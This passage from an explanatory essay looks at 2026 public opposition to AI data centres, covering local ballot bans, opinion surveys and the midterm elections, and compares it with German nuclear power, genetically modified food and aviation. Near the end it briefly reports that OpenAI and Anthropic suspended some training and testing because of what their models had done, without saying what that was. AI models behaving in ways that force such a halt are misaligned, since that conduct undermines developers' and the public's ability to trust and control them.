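Governments have also begun to act. State legislators filed more than 300 bills on data centres in the first six weeks of 2026, and proposals for statewide moratoriums appeared in 14 states. Maine came within one House vote of a statewide ban. American bans and pauses rose from about 20 in December 2025 to more than 500 by October 2026, according to a count by the bank Citi cited in *From Micron to AMD, AI Stocks Crater* (Kollmann, 2026).

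On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and favoured limits in 40 of them. In the Ohio towns of Urbana and Hubbard, about three-quarters voted for outright bans, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a requirement for public hearings before the local government approved large industrial projects. Such measures tend to reach the ballot where opponents are already organised, so the results probably overstate national opposition. But opposition is widespread. Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026) quotes a CNBC report that 63% of the electorate did not want an AI data centre nearby and 13% would support one.

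Many of the limits are narrower than a ban. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) explains that some apply only to sites above a set size, often 25 megawatts, and others last only for a set period, such as 180 days. State law often protects projects that already have approval. The 25-megawatt limit would still exclude the very large sites that AI developers want. Analysts at UBS estimated that construction pauses could put at risk about 30% of the data-centre capacity that America is expected to add in 2028.

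Public distrust does not necessarily hurt the companies people distrust. The day after the election, Amazon and Microsoft shares each rose 6% because investors thought slower construction would make existing data centres more valuable. The next day, the Nasdaq index fell 5.5%, and the seven largest technology companies together lost about $1 trillion in value (Mollman, 2026, *AI stocks rally after post-midterm rout; Trump doubles down on data centers*). Investors evidently believed opposition could slow the industry, but they were less sure which companies would lose. A developer with plenty of computing power might gain if newcomers could not build data centres.

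### What the opponents object to

Someone may oppose a data centre because she distrusts OpenAI, or because she expects her electricity bill to rise. Two surveys asked opponents for their reasons in different ways. Quinnipiac found that 65% of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their community, and gave opponents three possible reasons to accept or reject. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (Talking Points Memo, 2026) surveyed 1,000 adults in August, found the same 65% opposed, and let people explain in their own words.

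| Reason | Quinnipiac, from a list | Talking Points Memo, in their own words |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity or other utility costs | 72% | 10% |
| Water use, or the environment generally | 64% | 28% |
| Noise, or quality of life generally | 41% | 15% |
| Distrust of AI and the AI industry | Not on the list | 13% |

When cost was suggested to people, 72% cited it, compared with 10% when it was not, so many people who agree that cost matters do not think of it first. Quinnipiac's respondents had no way to say that they distrusted AI. Without prompting, 13% of people raised distrust of AI, a minority but more than raised utility costs. One person who raised distrust wanted AI "proven safe before any massive full scale deployment", which is close to the scientific condition in the Statement on Superintelligence.

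Other results suggest that the two attitudes are partly separate. CNBC found that nearly 55% of supporters of Donald Trump's MAGA movement wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress worked on regulations, but only 29% would support a data centre within ten miles of their home. So at least a quarter of them wanted AI development to continue but did not support a site nearby. The share of Americans very or extremely concerned about AI's environmental impact rose from 41% to 53% in a year (Ramakrishnan and Sanders, 2026, *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms*). People with that concern might welcome the same model if it used less power.

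Fortune (2026) cites an advisory firm's finding that only 8% of data centre opponents live near one. The figure means little without knowing how many Americans in general live near a data centre, though some have used it to treat the opposition as a protest against AI itself. If about 8% of all Americans live near one, proximity makes no difference to opposition. People can also worry about a distant data centre for local reasons, since it may raise electricity prices across a whole grid. A developer could therefore win over many opponents by paying for its own power plant and using less water.

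### The elections of November 2026

The Democrats won control of Congress on the same day as the local votes. NBC's exit poll found that 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also puts the figure at over half, but the two networks have long shared an exit poll, so this may be one result reported twice. Data centres were not the most important issue. Most opponents of data centres voted Democratic. Most Republicans also opposed having one nearby, but they still voted mainly for Republicans.

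The overall result has simpler explanations. CBS News (2026) describes the election as a referendum on Trump, with voters unhappy about the economy, tariffs and military action against Iran. In research published by Talking Points Memo, opponents of data centres were more likely to intend to vote Democratic, even after controlling for party, ideology and demographics. But people who had already decided to vote Democratic may instead have adopted their candidates' view of data centres.

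Newsweek's finding that members of Congress who supported data centres were more likely to lose has a similar problem. Republicans supported data centres more than Democrats did, so supporters would have lost more often in a bad year for Republicans, whatever voters thought of AI. A better test would compare Republicans who supported data centres with those who opposed them, in equally competitive districts.

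Data centres had more influence in some individual contests. Sherrod Brown made opposition to them central to his campaign for an Ohio Senate seat and beat Jon Husted, whom he called "the face of data centers". In Texas, Gina Hinojosa campaigned on an immediate moratorium and defeated Governor Greg Abbott, who had welcomed data centres to the state for years. Truthout's *The GOP Wasn’t the Only Midterms Loser* (2026) quotes a Republican memo which predicted that if Husted lost and data centres got the blame, politicians "will not go near the next one". Politicians who blame data centres for Husted's loss may change their policies even if the economy decided the election. Trump has not changed his, and days after the vote he threatened to penalise American companies that build data centres abroad, which would make it harder for them to escape local opposition by leaving.

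None of this is a public decision about whether to build superintelligence. Hinojosa can restrict data centres without taking a position on what anyone trains in them, and the audit laws passed so far regulate how developers work without addressing whether the public wants what they build.

### German nuclear power

Supporters of the practical argument often point to technologies that lost public support. An opinion article in IPS Journal argues that distrust can derail an entire technology once a crisis comes, citing Germany's decision to close its nuclear plants after the March 2011 Fukushima disaster.

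The German decision had a longer history. A strong anti-nuclear movement had existed since the 1970s, and the Chernobyl accident of 1986 convinced many more people that reactors were too dangerous. The last new reactor joined the grid in 1989. In 2002 a government that included the Green party passed a law to phase out the country's reactors. Angela Merkel's government extended their lives in 2010, months before Fukushima. It shut the seven oldest within days of the accident, and in June 2011 parliament voted to close all of them by the end of 2022. The last three closed in April 2023.

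The institutions that failed at Fukushima were Japanese, and Germany's reactor safety commission reported in May 2011 that German plants were better protected against floods and power failures. Germany still decided to phase out nuclear power. The Greens had just won the leadership of Baden-Württemberg, a rich state that Chancellor Merkel's party had governed for more than half a century. France kept its reactors after the same accident. Distrust had more effect in Germany because an established party could turn it into votes and a phase-out plan already existed.

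Germany had 17 nuclear reactors to close, all licensed and in known places, and could replace their electricity from other sources. A government that wanted to withdraw an AI model might have to deal with copies on computers in several countries. The phase-out also applied only to commercial power stations, so a research reactor near Munich that opened in 2004 was exempt.

### Genetically modified food

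In the mid-1990s British shoppers readily bought tomato purée labelled as made from genetically modified tomatoes. In 1996, after years of assurances that beef was safe, the British government admitted that "mad cow disease" had probably infected people. The regulators' failure over beef made people less willing to believe them about modified crops. By 1999 supermarkets had withdrawn the purée. Between 1998 and 2004 the European Union approved no new modified crops, and it later required labels and allowed member states to ban cultivation.

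American regulators treated most genetically modified foods much like other foods and did not require a label. IPS Journal reports that 37% of Americans considered such food safe in 2014 and 27% in 2020, compared with 88% of scientists in one survey. The real fall may be smaller, because the 2020 question let people say they did not know enough. Yet by 2020 more than 90% of American soya beans and maize were genetically modified. Many people ate modified ingredients they thought unsafe, because they did not know they were eating them or could not easily avoid them. Europeans were in a similar position with meat, because European farmers kept importing modified soya as animal feed.

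Distrust therefore affected sales where shoppers could see the difference and had an alternative on the same shelf. A European supermarket could change supplier at little cost, and shoppers lost almost nothing, because the main benefits of the early crops went to farmers. A person who gives up AI, however, may need hours more each week to do the same work, and avoiding it would be hard if her bank and her doctor used it. If the scientific consensus on food safety is right, Europe's refusal also shows that public distrust can stop a technology that isn't dangerous.

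### How aviation gained trust

Early aeroplanes crashed often, and most people thought flying was for daredevils. American manufacturers asked for federal regulation because they could not build a passenger business without it, and the Air Commerce Act of 1926 required licences for pilots and inspections for aircraft. In 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people on board, and two years later Congress created what is now the Federal Aviation Administration. Investigators published the causes of accidents, manufacturers and airlines made changes, and flying became steadily safer.

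After two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, regulators around the world grounded the model, and passengers kept flying on other models. This supports Knowles and Richards' theory that people trust a system of rules and inspectors more than a particular maker. The American regulator had performed badly and was among the last to act, but other regulators did not wait for it. Falling fares also persuaded people to fly, so regulation was not the only reason they continued.

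Aviation is the most encouraging precedent for AI developers, but the least applicable to superintelligence. Its regulators learned from thousands of accidents, none of which endangered people worldwide. Regulators could learn from the failures of chatbots and AI agents in a similar way if companies disclose them, because these failures are frequent and usually limited.

### Research, building and sale

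In all three precedents, scientists and engineers developed the technology without first winning the public's trust. The Wright brothers did not ask for permission to fly, and voters had no direct say over the first reactors or modified plants. The same has been true of AI. OpenAI and Anthropic suspended some of their training and testing in 2026 because of what their models had done, and they decided for themselves when to resume. Public hostility may have made them more cautious, but nobody outside the companies could have forced them to stop.

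Distrust has been most effective when a company needs a particular piece of land to build on and a few hundred residents can refuse it. It has reduced sales only when buyers had a good substitute, which AI users often lack. So far, then, AI developers have been able to proceed without public trust. There is good evidence that opposition can slow them down, though much of that opposition is about water and electricity.

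Developers can do part of the work of building superintelligence before anyone applies for a permit, because they train new models in data centres that already exist. They may then use a model inside the company for months before selling it. Limits on new sites could delay the next generation of models by restricting computing power, but they would not stop a company that already had enough.
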